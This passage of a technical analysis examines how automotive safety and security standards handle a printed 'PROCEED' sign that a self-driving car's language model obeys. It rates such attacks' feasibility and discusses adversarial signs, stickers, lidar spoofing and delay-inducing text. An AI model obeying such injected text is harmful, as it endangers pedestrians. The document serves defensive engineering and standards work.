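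The new edition may not resolve this. It was a working draft in July 2026, and the scope ISO published for it keeps both exclusions in the same words. A working draft is an early stage, so the committee may have just copied this text from the 2022 edition and can still change it.

The introduction to the 2022 edition also has a table that assigns causes of hazardous events to standards. Four of its rows could apply to the sign:

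| Cause | Standards assigned | Does the sign fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 | Yes: the model treats a placard as an order |
| Impact from the surroundings, such as other users, passive infrastructure or weather | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and others | Yes: the sign is an object beside the road |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 | Doubtful: only if the author means no harm and putting up a sign counts as using the car |
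| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 | Only if obeying a placard counts as a security vulnerability |

The table in the 2022 edition keeps the draft's narrower wording, so the table and the scope set the boundary in different places. There is a good case that ISO 21448 covers the sign under the table, but the scope excludes anything that counts as a cybersecurity threat, even if it fits the table's first two rows. No row names both ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434, so a carmaker has no guidance on how to divide the work between them.

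### The case for a triggering condition

ISO's definition of a triggering condition is the best argument for including the sign. It defines the term as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, and places no limit on how the condition arises. The standard's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. A home-made "proceed" sign is also uncommon and looks unusual. The standard gives uncommon road signs, missing from the specification, as an example of an insufficiency, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* adds that the triggering condition for a missed object can include the object's unusual appearance.

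A car receives the same light from a sign, and reacts in the same way, whether the person who made it was malicious, careless or joking. The remedy is often the same too. For example, better stereo-matching software should help with ordinary fences as well as projected attack patterns. It would be odd for the safety team to fix a weakness triggered by a fence but set it aside if the trigger were a projector.

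Others have used SOTIF methods this way. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) builds on the SOTIF improvement cycle and examines which parts of a system fail, and which stay safe, when an attacker compromises some of the sensors. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, acknowledge that research on adversarial examples usually counts as cybersecurity, but argue that SOTIF work should include it because malicious signs and obstacles are part of the car's operating environment. They also suggest using adversarial patterns as test cases that stand in for bad weather and sensor failures. These are researchers' proposals and do not determine how ISO's exclusion applies.

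### The case for a security threat

The plain wording of the scope supports the opposite reading, and at least one published safety case follows it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) argues for the safety of a machine-learning component in an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians. It excludes security because SOTIF "explicitly excludes antagonistic attacks". ISO had not yet published the final standard, and the 2021 draft's wording was narrower than that summary, but the final scope comes close to it. The safety case therefore does not cover attacks that deliberately hide a pedestrian from the detector.

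A stronger argument than the wording is that an adversary breaks the link between testing and risk. ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For signs that appear on the road by chance, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ P(sign s) × P(failure, given sign s)

where the sum covers all the signs the car might meet. Engineers can estimate the first factor from road data and the second from tests. An attacker can instead search for the sign that works best, so for a car that meets it the probability can rise to

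the highest value of P(failure, given sign s) among the signs the attacker can find.

The endurance run has the same problem. If somebody posts that sign's design online and copies appear at one crossing approach in 100,000 instead of one in ten million, the failure rate rises from a tenth of the target to ten times the target. This happens even though nothing in the car has changed and the test results are as valid as before.

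Fixing the weakness may not solve the problem permanently either. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) treats adversarial attacks mainly as a security limitation and observes that attackers respond to each defence by designing stronger attacks. Natural conditions such as fog do not worsen in response to a better camera. The SOTIF process moves scenarios from unknown to known and then makes them safe. This works best if new scenarios gradually run out, but an attacker can keep creating them.

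Scenario frequencies also change without attackers, as supporters of the first view can fairly point out. Electric scooters, for instance, spread through cities within a few years, but their routes did not depend on which cars would fail to detect them. Only with attacks does a scenario's frequency depend on the car's own weaknesses, and there is no obvious way to represent that dependence in ISO 21448's validation targets.

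The statistical objection is convincing, but it concerns only how often a sign will appear and gives no reason to leave the car's response to the sign out of the SOTIF analysis. A carmaker can treat the sign as a triggering condition when it looks for insufficiencies and changes the design, and then test the car with the sign already in place, without relying on the sign being rare. It cannot do this for every conceivable attack, because some need equipment or knowledge that few people have. Deciding which attacks are realistic requires assessing their feasibility, which ISO/SAE 21434 provides for and ISO 21448 does not.

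### Three signs with the same word

Suppose a roadworks sign that once read "PROCEED WHEN CLEAR" has faded to "PROCEED", and a car obeys it and drives at a pedestrian. Nobody intended this, so the sign is a triggering condition whether or not that term also covers deliberate attacks. Road surveys can measure how common faded signs are, and the whole SOTIF process applies, including the endurance run.

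A prankster who knows nothing about the car's software might print "PROCEED" on a board of the same size and fix it to a post. Under the first view, this is the same as the faded sign. Under the second, the act is deliberate and the exclusion may apply, but the argument about searching hardly does, because the prankster has tried only one design. A fleet operator could even use its recordings to estimate how often such pranks happen, unless a popular video suddenly made them more common. Excluding the prank would also be awkward in practice, because an engineer who found the word "PROCEED" in a camera recording could not tell which standard governed it without finding out who put it there and why.

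The third sign comes from a search like CHAI's. The second view is strongest here, because road surveys cannot predict how common such signs will be and the CHAI tests showed that a model can resist plain signs but still obey an optimised one. A SOTIF team that tested only faded and home-made signs could see the car stop every time and still miss a vulnerability to optimised signs.

Even so, the optimised sign exploits the same insufficiency as the other two. If the car always gives a detected pedestrian priority over text, it stops for all three signs. If the developers instead train the model to ignore such signs, the training may work on the first two but fail on the optimised one. The type of sign therefore matters more for judging how far to trust a fix than for deciding who must make it.

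### Misread text and obeyed text

In the examples so far, the model reads the word correctly. It could also misread a word, for instance if stickers on a genuine stop sign made it read "STOP" as a speed limit. ISO 21448 can cover both failures, but in different parts of the process.

Misread text is a performance insufficiency in perception, very close to the standard's example of a misidentified road sign. The team can find it during sensing verification by comparing the software's output with the true sign. Dirt, snow and fading cause similar errors without any attacker, so ordinary test data contain at least some relevant cases. No recognition system will ever read every damaged or altered sign correctly, so the team has to argue that the remaining error rate is acceptable, which again raises the problem of frequencies.

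Obeyed text passes the same comparison. The insufficiency is in the specification, which does not define whose instructions the car should follow. The team should find it when verifying the planning algorithm, but only if the test scenarios include written instructions. Obeyed text is also a form of prompt injection, which security researchers already study, so a safety team is more likely to refer it to security colleagues and can cite the exclusion as a reason.

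A car can wrongly obey text that nobody placed to deceive it. A board reading "GO" may face the wrong lane at roadworks, a notice may be addressed to cyclists, and an advertisement may urge everyone not to stop. If the car treats such text as an instruction, it has a problem with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO 21448 covers, even without an attack.

Once the team has recognized it, obeyed text may also be easier to deal with than misread text. If ordinary software enforces the rule that text cannot cancel a stop, the developers can check the rule for every recommendation the model can produce. The evidence then no longer depends on which signs the testers tried or how often real ones appear. The rule still works only if the detector keeps reporting the pedestrian, so an attacker who can also hide the pedestrian would defeat it. Developers generally can't write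 a comparable rule for misread text. If a car reads "STOP" as a speed limit at an empty junction, there may be no detected pedestrian or vehicle to contradict that reading, and the car needs another source, such as a map, to know that it should stop.

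## ISO/SAE 21434, UN Regulation No. 155 and threat analysis

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so a safety team that regards the printed sign as an attack will probably pass it to colleagues who work under the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Their main procedure is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). A HARA starts from what the car might do wrong, while a TARA also considers who might cause this and how easily. For the command-sign example, the risk value ranges from 2 to 5 on a five-point scale, depending mostly on how much of the attacker's work somebody else has already done.

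### The steps of a TARA

Before the analysis starts, the team defines the item, the set of components that implements a vehicle function. Here the item includes the cameras, detector, language model and planner that implement automated driving. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) summarizes the steps of the analysis, and the table applies them to the command-sign example.

| Step | What the team does | Command-sign example |
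|---|---|---|
| Assets | Lists what needs protection, and which property of it | The integrity of the decision to drive or stop |
| Damage scenario | Describes the harm to road users | The car drives into the occupied crossing |
| Threat scenario | Describes how an asset could be compromised | Somebody gets the planner to accept a false instruction |
| Attack path | Lists the attacker's actions | Print the sign, fix it to a post, leave |
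| Impact | Rates the harm from negligible to severe | Severe, because the pedestrian may not survive |
| Attack feasibility | Rates how easy the path is, from very low to high | Depends on the attacker |
| Risk value | Combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5 | Depends on feasibility |
| Treatment | Avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk | The manufacturer decides |

A team looking for attack paths could easily miss the sign. According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), the team can start from either the threat scenario or known vulnerabilities. Starting from the threat scenario, engineers who are used to computer networks might list only forged wireless messages and malicious software updates. A team that started from known vulnerabilities and had read the research by Burbano and colleagues would find the sign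 at once.

### Two scores for the same sign

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a way to rate feasibility, but one of its annexes gives three example methods. The most detailed awards points for five factors, and more points mean a harder attack:

- Elapsed time covers finding a weakness as well as developing and carrying out the attack.
- Expertise is the skill the attacker needs.
- Knowledge of the item depends on how closely the manufacturer guards the information the attacker needs.
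- The window of opportunity is the attacker's access to the target.
- Equipment ranges from ordinary tools to purpose-built devices.

The table scores the command-sign example for two attackers. The first copies a design that someone else has posted online and that works on this car. The second has to optimise a sign against the manufacturer's own language model, which is not public. The points for each level are the standard's example values, but the levels chosen are only illustrative.

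| Factor | Levels and points | Copied sign | Optimised sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 0 | 17 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 4 |
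| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | | 1 | 38 |
| Feasibility | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | High | Very low |
| Risk value for severe impact | High 5, medium 4, low 3, very low 2 | **5** | **2** |

Someone with a printer can copy the sign in an afternoon. Access is easy because anyone can reach a roadside post, and the sign can stay up until a car and a pedestrian arrive together. Designing the sign requires access to a car of the same type, or a copy of the model it runs, for long enough to test many candidates. The 7 points for knowledge apply only if the operator keeps the model's standing instructions confidential.

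The last row follows the standard's example risk matrix. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) gives the values for high and low feasibility, and Breier and Hou give the value for very low.

A car that used a commercially available language model would fall between the two columns. Suppose the search takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4), and the attacker needs a restricted prompt (3), easy access (1) and standard equipment (0). The sum is 14, so feasibility is medium and the risk value is 4. One point fewer would make feasibility high and the risk value 5.

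### First attackers and followers

Both columns can describe the same printed sign. The attack is very hard for anyone except the sign's designer until the designer posts the design, after which it is trivial.

Breier and Hou found a similar jump in feasibility for attacks on vehicle hardware. The first attacker may need weeks or months, but a follower needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. They gave an attack that uses electromagnetic pulses to disturb a software check all four feasibility ratings, depending on the attacker's access and on whether somebody had already published the method. They note that evaluators of smart cards rate the effort of devising an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, which ISO/SAE 21434 does not do. For a sign or a printed object that fools two sensors, the effort of repeating the attack is the better guide to feasibility.

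A risk value of 2 may be too low even before anyone publishes a design. If several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard allows analysts to use the rating of the easiest. A plain homemade sign is one of these paths, and signs in a plain design often worked on GPT-4o in the CHAI tests. A manufacturer that hasn't tried many plain signs on its own car therefore has little reason to assume that an attacker needs a six-month search. Breier and Hou propose that a hardware component get no credit for resisting an attack until there is evidence that it does, and the same rule would suit signs.

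A risk value of 5 does not predict that anybody will put up a sign, because feasibility is not a probability. The five factors cover neither motive nor how often a sign works once it is in place, so a sign that works on one car in twenty can score the same as one that works on every car. Breier and Hou also cite Schröder and Breier, who concluded in work on machine-learning models in automated driving that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort.

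The standard's other two example methods are less suitable for signs. One looks only at how the attacker reaches the target, and rates network access high, adjacent access medium, local access low and physical access very low. The other uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a scale for rating software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V depends on the type of access, C on the attack's complexity, P on the privileges the attacker needs, and U on whether a user has to act. For physical access, V is 0.20, and Breier and Hou calculate that E then cannot exceed 0.91. Any E up to 1.05 counts as very low, so a team that classed the sign as physical access, because it is an object in the street, would get a risk value of 2 even for a copied sign. This category fits badly because the attacker never touches the car, but the other categories describe ways of reaching a computer and fit no better.

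### A road sign under the standard's definitions

The scores matter only if the standard covers the sign. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), applies to electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, including their components and interfaces, so a printed sign is out of scope. Systems outside the vehicle, such as servers, are also out of scope, though developers may consider them. At most, the sign is part of the "operational environment", the setting with which the item interacts. A manufacturer can write requirements for that environment, such as a ban on unofficial signs near crossings, but cannot enforce them.

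The car's response to the sign could still be in scope, depending on how the standard defines an asset, a vulnerability and an attack path.

An asset is an object that has value or contributes to value, and has at least one cybersecurity property, such as integrity, whose compromise can lead to damage. The camera image is a doubtful candidate, because the camera recorded a real sign correctly and the image's integrity is intact. (A laser attack on a lidar is different, since the false echoes corrupt the measurement.) The decision to drive or stop is a better candidate, because an attacker has changed it without authority.

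In ISO/SAE 21434, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit as part of an attack path. The standard defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", and its first example is a missing requirement or specification. A planner with no rule about whose instructions to follow closely matches that example.

An attack path is a set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario. The definition does not require the attacker to break into a computer or use an electronic interface, so printing a sign and fixing it to a post qualifies. An attack path can therefore run through sensor input, even when the sensor accurately reports what is there.

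These definitions do not cover someone who steps into the road to make a driverless car stop. That person deliberately exploits a characteristic of the car, but the characteristic is not a weakness, because a car should stop for a person in the road.

A more serious objection is that the standard's general description of its analyses refers to adversaries with malicious intent and to damage from compromised electronic systems. A prankster may mean no harm, and in the command-sign example all the electronics work as designed. However, the clause with this description is only informational, so the definitions should carry more weight.

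Kühr, Hamad and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on vehicle camera security in a 2024 survey, also titled *SoK*, and used ISO/SAE 21434 to classify the risks of attacks, including printed images and stickers. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) mentions an earlier TARA of vehicle perception that included a scenario with adversarial traffic signs.

The manufacturer's cybersecurity team should therefore take responsibility for the car's response, even though the sign is not part of any item. The team would not be responsible for the car's response to a faded roadworks sign that happens to read "PROCEED", because there is no attack path without a deliberate action. The car's weakness is the same in both cases. The standard requires organizations to set up communication between cybersecurity and related disciplines such as functional safety, and gives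 the exchange of threat scenarios and hazard information as an example. Without that exchange, each team could assume that the other was dealing with the weakness.

### Treatments when the road stays open

Security engineers often protect a system by restricting access to it, for example with passwords or a locked port. A manufacturer cannot restrict access to a public street, so it has to treat the risk another way.

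It could avoid the risk by stopping the language model's advice from reaching the planner near crossings, but it would lose any benefit the advice brings there. It could also keep the car off streets with crossings, but this would rule out most city taxi services.

Making the attack harder could reduce the risk. Keeping the model and its instructions secret can add as many as 11 points for knowledge, and restricting queries lengthens the search. But these measures affect only the person who designs the sign, and a single leaked design cancels the benefit. The survey by Kühr and colleagues found no research devoted solely to defences in the physical world, such as changes to the signs themselves.

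The software rule that text can never cancel a reason to stop would last longer, because the attacker would also have to hide the pedestrian. With a published laser method, this might take an expert (6) up to a month (4), with public knowledge (0), moderate access (4) and bespoke equipment (7). The sum is 21, so feasibility is low and the risk value falls from 5 to 3. These ratings are also illustrative and assume that the car detects pedestrians with lidar alone. If the attacker also had to fool the camera, the sum would be higher.

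Under the rule, a printed "STOP" can still hold up traffic. If the team rates a needless stop as moderate impact, high feasibility again gives a risk value of 3.

Sharing the risk with an insurer or the model's supplier spreads the cost of an accident but does not protect the pedestrian. If the manufacturer retains the risk on the basis of assumptions, it records a cybersecurity claim, which explains why the risk is acceptable. It may also need to monitor whether the assumptions still hold. The manufacturer could not truthfully claim that an attack using a copied sign is too difficult to carry out.

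The manufacturer also could not dismiss the sign as trivial. ISO/SAE 21434 allows developers to omit much of the later design and validation work for threat scenarios with a risk value of 1, but in the example matrix a severe impact always gives at least 2. If the team rated the pedestrian's injuries as major instead of severe, very low attack feasibility would give a value of 1 and the exemption would apply.

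The evidence belongs in a cybersecurity case, a structured argument that the remaining risks are not unreasonable. Some of it can come from penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attacks. In this example, they would search for effective signs as persistently as an attacker would, and try them on the finished car with a dummy on the crossing.

A companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, may make the goal of this work more explicit. Breier and Hou describe it as under publication in October 2026. It introduces "targeted attack feasibility", the feasibility that should remain after the manufacturer adds its protections. If a manufacturer set this to "low" for the crossing collision, it would need to show that a sign alone cannot cause the collision.

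The document also develops cybersecurity assurance levels, which determine how rigorously a team has to work. In ISO/SAE 21434's example, an attack that needs physical access never gets more than the second-lowest of four levels. Classing the sign as physical access would therefore lower the required rigour as well as the risk value.

### The threat list in UN Regulation No. 155

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155 make cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a type of vehicle. A manufacturer needs a risk assessment for each vehicle type and a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system.

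Annex 5 of *UN Regulation No. 155* (UN Economic Commission for Europe [UNECE], 2025) lists threats that every assessment has to consider. In this version, which took effect in January 2025, entry 32.1 includes "manipulation of the information collected by a sensor". The example is a magnet used to tamper with the Hall effect sensor connected to the gearbox. The sensor responds to magnetic fields, so a magnet beside it can falsify the reading.

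Like the sign, the magnet changes what a sensor receives without altering any software. But someone has to reach the gearbox to attach the magnet, and the only mitigation listed for this entry is to prevent and detect unauthorized access. This can work against the magnet but not against a sign, because the sign's maker needs no access to the car.

None of the entries names adversarial inputs, road signs or text in the scene. Several others come close:

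| Entry | Threat | Listed mitigation | Fit with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Spoofed messages, such as satellite signals | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | Only if a sign counts as a message |
| 6.1 | Information from an unreliable or untrusted source | The same | Good, except that the entry concerns communication channels |
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Poor: a laser fits better |
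| 20.4 | Falsified driving data, such as mileage or speed | Access control, or comparing data from different sources | Poor, but comparing sources could help |

For this example, the most useful idea in the annex is the comparison of sources in the last row. A map or a pedestrian detection could contradict the sign, if the planner gives it priority over the text.

The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", and must find another appropriate mitigation where the listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. A manufacturer that knows about printed commands should therefore assess them, and cannot rely on access control to deal with them. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered all the listed threats, but enforcement is less certain for an unlisted threat because the authority must first decide that it is relevant.

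The TARA score may affect what the authority tests. UNECE requires authorities to focus their tests on risks that the assessment rates as high, though not to limit them to these. An authority should therefore test a sign with a risk value of 5, but might never test the same sign if its value were 2. The regulation also expects authorities to have staff who understand automotive risk assessment, and a footnote gives ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and the predecessor of ISO 21448 as examples. A reviewer who knows all three may notice a hazard that each of the manufacturer's teams has left to another.

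After approval, manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles for attacks, report on this at least once a year and provide data for investigating incidents. An attack that uses a sign leaves no trace of an intrusion, so investigators would need the camera image and the language model's recommendation. The manufacturer would have to decide in advance to store both.

### European warnings and later amendments

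A 2021 report for the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) described altered signs as a cybersecurity problem. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, by Dede, Hamon and colleagues, noted that such attacks may not require access to a vehicle's internal systems. In the first of its five hypothetical scenarios, an attacker studies a car's camera and image classifier, designs an alteration and applies it to a road marking or sign.

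They rated the impact as medium to high but the potential to spread as low, because only cars that pass the altered sign are affected. The low rating is reasonable for a single sign, but too low for a design that many people can print. Their countermeasures include using several sensors, checking signs against a digital map and receiving sign information by radio. A map could show that no official "proceed" sign stands at the crossing, but it could also cause the car to reject a genuine temporary sign.

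In another of their scenarios, an attacker puts up signs that look like stop signs but read "SHOP". Driverless cars stop and report an anomaly, and a human operator corrects the model so that it no longer stops for "SHOP". After the manufacturer sends this update to its fleet, the attacker uses a sticker to change the "T" on a real stop sign to an "H", and cars drive through. This attack corrupts the model's training, whereas the command-sign attack needs no such preparation because the model already treats the words as an instruction.

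The JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) called adversarial examples the main threat to automated vehicles. In its test, a sticker made a sign-recognition system classify a stop sign as an end-of-speed-limit sign. It also argued that vehicle testing had to change to account for AI.

GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists later proposals to amend UN Regulation No. 155, dated March to May 2026. They include proposals on vehicles built in several stages, approval of separate electronic devices and the responsibilities of approval authorities. A British proposal from April, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), would revise the tables in Annex 5 to cover risks from companies that operate automated vehicles. It also covers threats such as spoofed messages and malicious code. None of these proposals addresses adversarial inputs or text in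 the scene.

In January 2023, an SAE International expert objected to the annex's example of spoofed satellite signals, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The expert feared that the example could become a design restriction, and argued that it should not be listed until cryptographic authentication was in wide use. A new entry requiring cars to verify road signs would face the same objection, because an ordinary painted sign carries nothing for a car to authenticate. An entry on the car's response to false signs would be more practical. It could require, for example, that unverified text never override a detected pedestrian.

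## Safety and security analysed together

A carmaker can combine its safety and security analyses so that neither team leaves the false sign to the other. There are at least two ways to do this. One is to run HARA and TARA side by side on a single component, which gives results that fit standards carmakers already follow. The other is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which the analyst identifies which of the car's own commands would be dangerous and why its software might issue them. Only STPA covers the printed command, and only if the analyst diagrams the car's control structure correctly.

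### One camera module, two analyses

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner combined HARA and TARA in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They assume a car that can drive itself without constant supervision in at least some conditions (SAE Level 3 or higher) and has separate modules for perception, planning and control. Both analyses start from the same item, a camera perception module that uses deep neural networks. The module takes in images and sends the planner a list of objects or a labelled map of the image.

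The researchers then apply both analyses to five neural network limitations from Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger's *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020).

| The network lacks | Hazard in the HARA | Example of a threat in the TARA |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | Somebody puts an object it has never seen in front of the car |
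| Efficiency | It responds too late for the car to brake or steer | Flickering lights slow it down |
| Explainability | Engineers cannot trace its failures, which stay hidden | An attacker causes errors that nobody can trace |
| Plausibility | It reports a false obstacle and the car swerves or brakes | An attacker adds objects with unrealistic shapes |
| Robustness | It misclassifies an input that somebody has crafted | A sticker on a vehicle makes it see an empty road |

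The shared table is useful for a case like an altered stop sign, because the sensitivity to small changes that makes a network fail by accident also lets an attacker design a sticker that causes a failure deliberately. Listing both causes in one row makes it harder for either the safety or the security team to assume that the other is responsible for the weakness.

### The ratings for crafted inputs

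Most attacks on signs and obstacles belong in the robustness row. In the HARA, Pavlitska and colleagues rate this row C3 for controllability, because a car at Level 4 or above has no driver to take over. The resulting safety goal is that perception models must be robust against adversarial manipulation of sensor inputs or the surroundings.

In the TARA, the same limitation leads to three threats, all of which they rate as high risk:

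| Threat | Feasibility | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A crafted object in the scene adds noise to the sensor data | Medium: needs physical access | Robust training, attack detection |
| Manipulated images corrupt the training data | High: easy to inject | Monitoring of the dataset |
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | Training on attacked images, robustness to physical attacks |

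The security goals are to prevent anyone from injecting or modifying sensor data and to avoid perception errors caused by adversarial inputs. The second goal is almost the same requirement as the safety goal, which supports analysing safety and security together. But no step of the workflow specifies which team has to meet that requirement and produce the evidence.

Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, unsupported by incident data or a wider group of experts. Some are debatable. For example, they rate corrupting the training data as easier than putting a sticker on a vehicle, although the first requires getting images into a carmaker's dataset and the second only requires reaching a parked car. The sticker attack could be harder if the attacker had to design the sticker from scratch, but the table does not specify whether the attacker designs or copies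 it. Under the example scores in ISO/SAE 21434, that difference alone can change the feasibility rating of a sign attack from very low to high.

Other analysts have rated similar attacks differently. Rahim, Ali and Barabady (2025), in *Navigating Security and Safety Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, give adversarial attacks on camera inputs a high likelihood and a critical impact, and recommend immediate action. They cite security research and reported cases, but published attacks are much better evidence that an attack is possible than of how often people try it. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, a report from the University of California's Institute of Transportation Studies, instead tries to quantify the risk of physical attacks. Its starting point is that a highly successful attack may pose little risk if it is conspicuous, expensive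 or hard to set up. A printed command is conspicuous, but cheap and easy to put up.

A more basic problem is that the exposure class should rate how often a driving situation arises, but the robustness row doesn't specify one, such as approaching a crossing. It lists the hazard only as a misclassification due to crafted inputs. It is therefore unclear whether the class rates how often a driving situation arises or how often attacks occur. If it rates attacks, a rare but deadly one could get a low ASIL.

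The rows are also based on different kinds of car. Pavlitska and colleagues chose C2 for implausible outputs because a driver may be able to regain control. A driverless car has no driver to do this, and changing C2 to C3 would normally raise the ASIL by one level, so a manufacturer of driverless cars cannot copy that rating.

Grosse and Alahi (2024), in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, covered a much wider range of attacks with a simpler method. They reviewed over 170 papers on attacks that include adversarial examples, hidden triggers planted during training, privacy breaches and the copying of models, and devised their own qualitative measures of exposure and severity. Their "exposure" explicitly refers to attacks, which avoids confusion with the ISO 26262 term but means it cannot be used in a HARA. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that the study does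 not carry out a complete TARA. Their own joint workflow is closer to what a carmaker has to document, while Grosse and Alahi show more fully which attacks researchers have studied. Grosse and Alahi conclude that the field needs more realistic evaluations and more studies of whole systems. That conclusion also applies to the joint workflow, since a rating for one camera module cannot show what the car would do.

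### A correct output and a wrong decision

In the command-sign example, the camera module makes no mistake. The dangerous decision comes later, in a language model and a planner outside the item. A perception module could therefore fully meet the safety goal for robustness and the car still drive into the crossing.

A team could enlarge the item to include the language model and planner. The analysis would then need a sixth limitation, because none of the five describes a model that follows instructions from someone with no right to give them. The closest is lack of plausibility, whose threats include an out-of-place object that leads to wrong control decisions. But it doesn't cover a board that reads "proceed", because the board is a plausible object and the model can read it correctly.

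*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) comes closer to filling this gap by treating the step from perception to decision as a possible point of attack. It divides the vehicle's AI into a personal agent and a "driving strategy agent", and examines how distortions in other layers, including perception, can reach these agents and escalate into unsafe behaviour.

A team could also add security to an existing safety technique. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) adds security guidewords to HAZOP, which prompts engineers with guidewords such as "late" or "more", and puts safety and security experts in the same team.

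### STPA and its security extension

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) and later teaching material divide the analysis into four steps: defining the losses and hazards, modelling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and identifying the scenarios that lead to loss.

The control structure is made up of loops. In each loop, a controller, which can be a person or software, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses the feedback to update a model of the process, and a set of rules determines the next command from that model. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that was about to land. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the computer received a signal that indicated touchdown. The computer registered the spacecraft as landed and disabled the thrusters. According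 to slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, the spacecraft was still 40 metres up. The sensor had responded to a real vibration and the software had followed its rules, so a search for broken parts would have found little.

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended this approach to deliberate attacks. Their framework, STPA-Sec, focuses on the structure that let the system enter a vulnerable state rather than on the threat that exploits that state. A team doing a TARA has to imagine the attacker's path, whereas with STPA-Sec it can start with a dangerous command and work backwards, without knowing in advance that anyone has attacked a car with printed text.

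### The printed command in four steps

The loss is a person's death or injury. INCOSE includes intentional losses in its general definition, so the safety and security teams can use the same list. The hazard is that the car drives into the crossing while a pedestrian is on it.

STPA does not supply this hazard. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues applied the method to a driverless car in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*. They stress that the analyst has to write down the hazards at the start, and that some publications wrongly present STPA as a way to find them. A HARA can provide the list of hazards.

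The second step is the control structure. VTT, the Finnish research centre, describes it as a hierarchy in which elements with more power of command sit nearer the top, commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. For this car, a much simplified version has four levels:

- Road authorities set the rules, police officers can direct traffic, and the operator's remote staff may be able to instruct the car.
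- The planner decides whether to drive or brake.
- The control layer turns the decision into throttle, brake and steering commands.
- The car moves along a road with a pedestrian on it.

In the diagram, data from the cameras and lidar travel up to the planner as feedback, partly through the detector and partly through the language model, while orders reach the planner only from the top level. The sign's image travels up as feedback, like the images of trees and parked cars, but its words are an order. When the language model turns the observation that the sign reads "proceed" into a recommendation to proceed, whoever printed the sign has the influence of a road authority, although the diagram gives that person no place in the chain of command.

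Developers cannot simply block instructions that arrive as sensor feedback, because the car also receives legitimate instructions from traffic lights, official signs and police officers mainly through its cameras. The car needs some substitute for a human driver's knowledge of who has authority on a road.

In the third step, the team takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe, using a fixed set of guidewords. Graubohm and colleagues started from a similar hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian, and identified 14 unsafe control actions related to two kinds of vehicle behaviour: failing to stop, and swerving out of the lane. For the planner's braking command in the command-sign example, the guidewords give at least four:

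| Guideword | Unsafe control action | How text could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The planner does not brake for the pedestrian | A "proceed" sign outweighs the detection |
| Wrongly provided | The planner brakes hard on a clear road, with a car close behind | Somebody puts up a home-made "stop" sign |
| Too late | The planner starts braking after the available 2.3 seconds | The planner waits for a model that a text has sent into long reasoning |
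| Too short | The planner releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still crossing | The camera can read a small sign only after the car has stopped |

An analyst who started with the "proceed" sign and asked only whether the car stops could easily miss the last two rows. Researchers have already demonstrated text that delays a model's answer and text that works only at close range.

The fourth step is to identify why the planner would fail to brake. It might receive false feedback, for instance because a laser has hidden the pedestrian from the lidar. In this example the detector works, so the cause must come after detection. The planner might misinterpret the scene, for instance by taking the sign to mean that the pedestrian will wait. Or it might interpret the scene correctly but apply a wrong rule that gives the sign priority over the pedestrian. GPT-4o's answers in the CHAI tests suggested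 both kinds of error.

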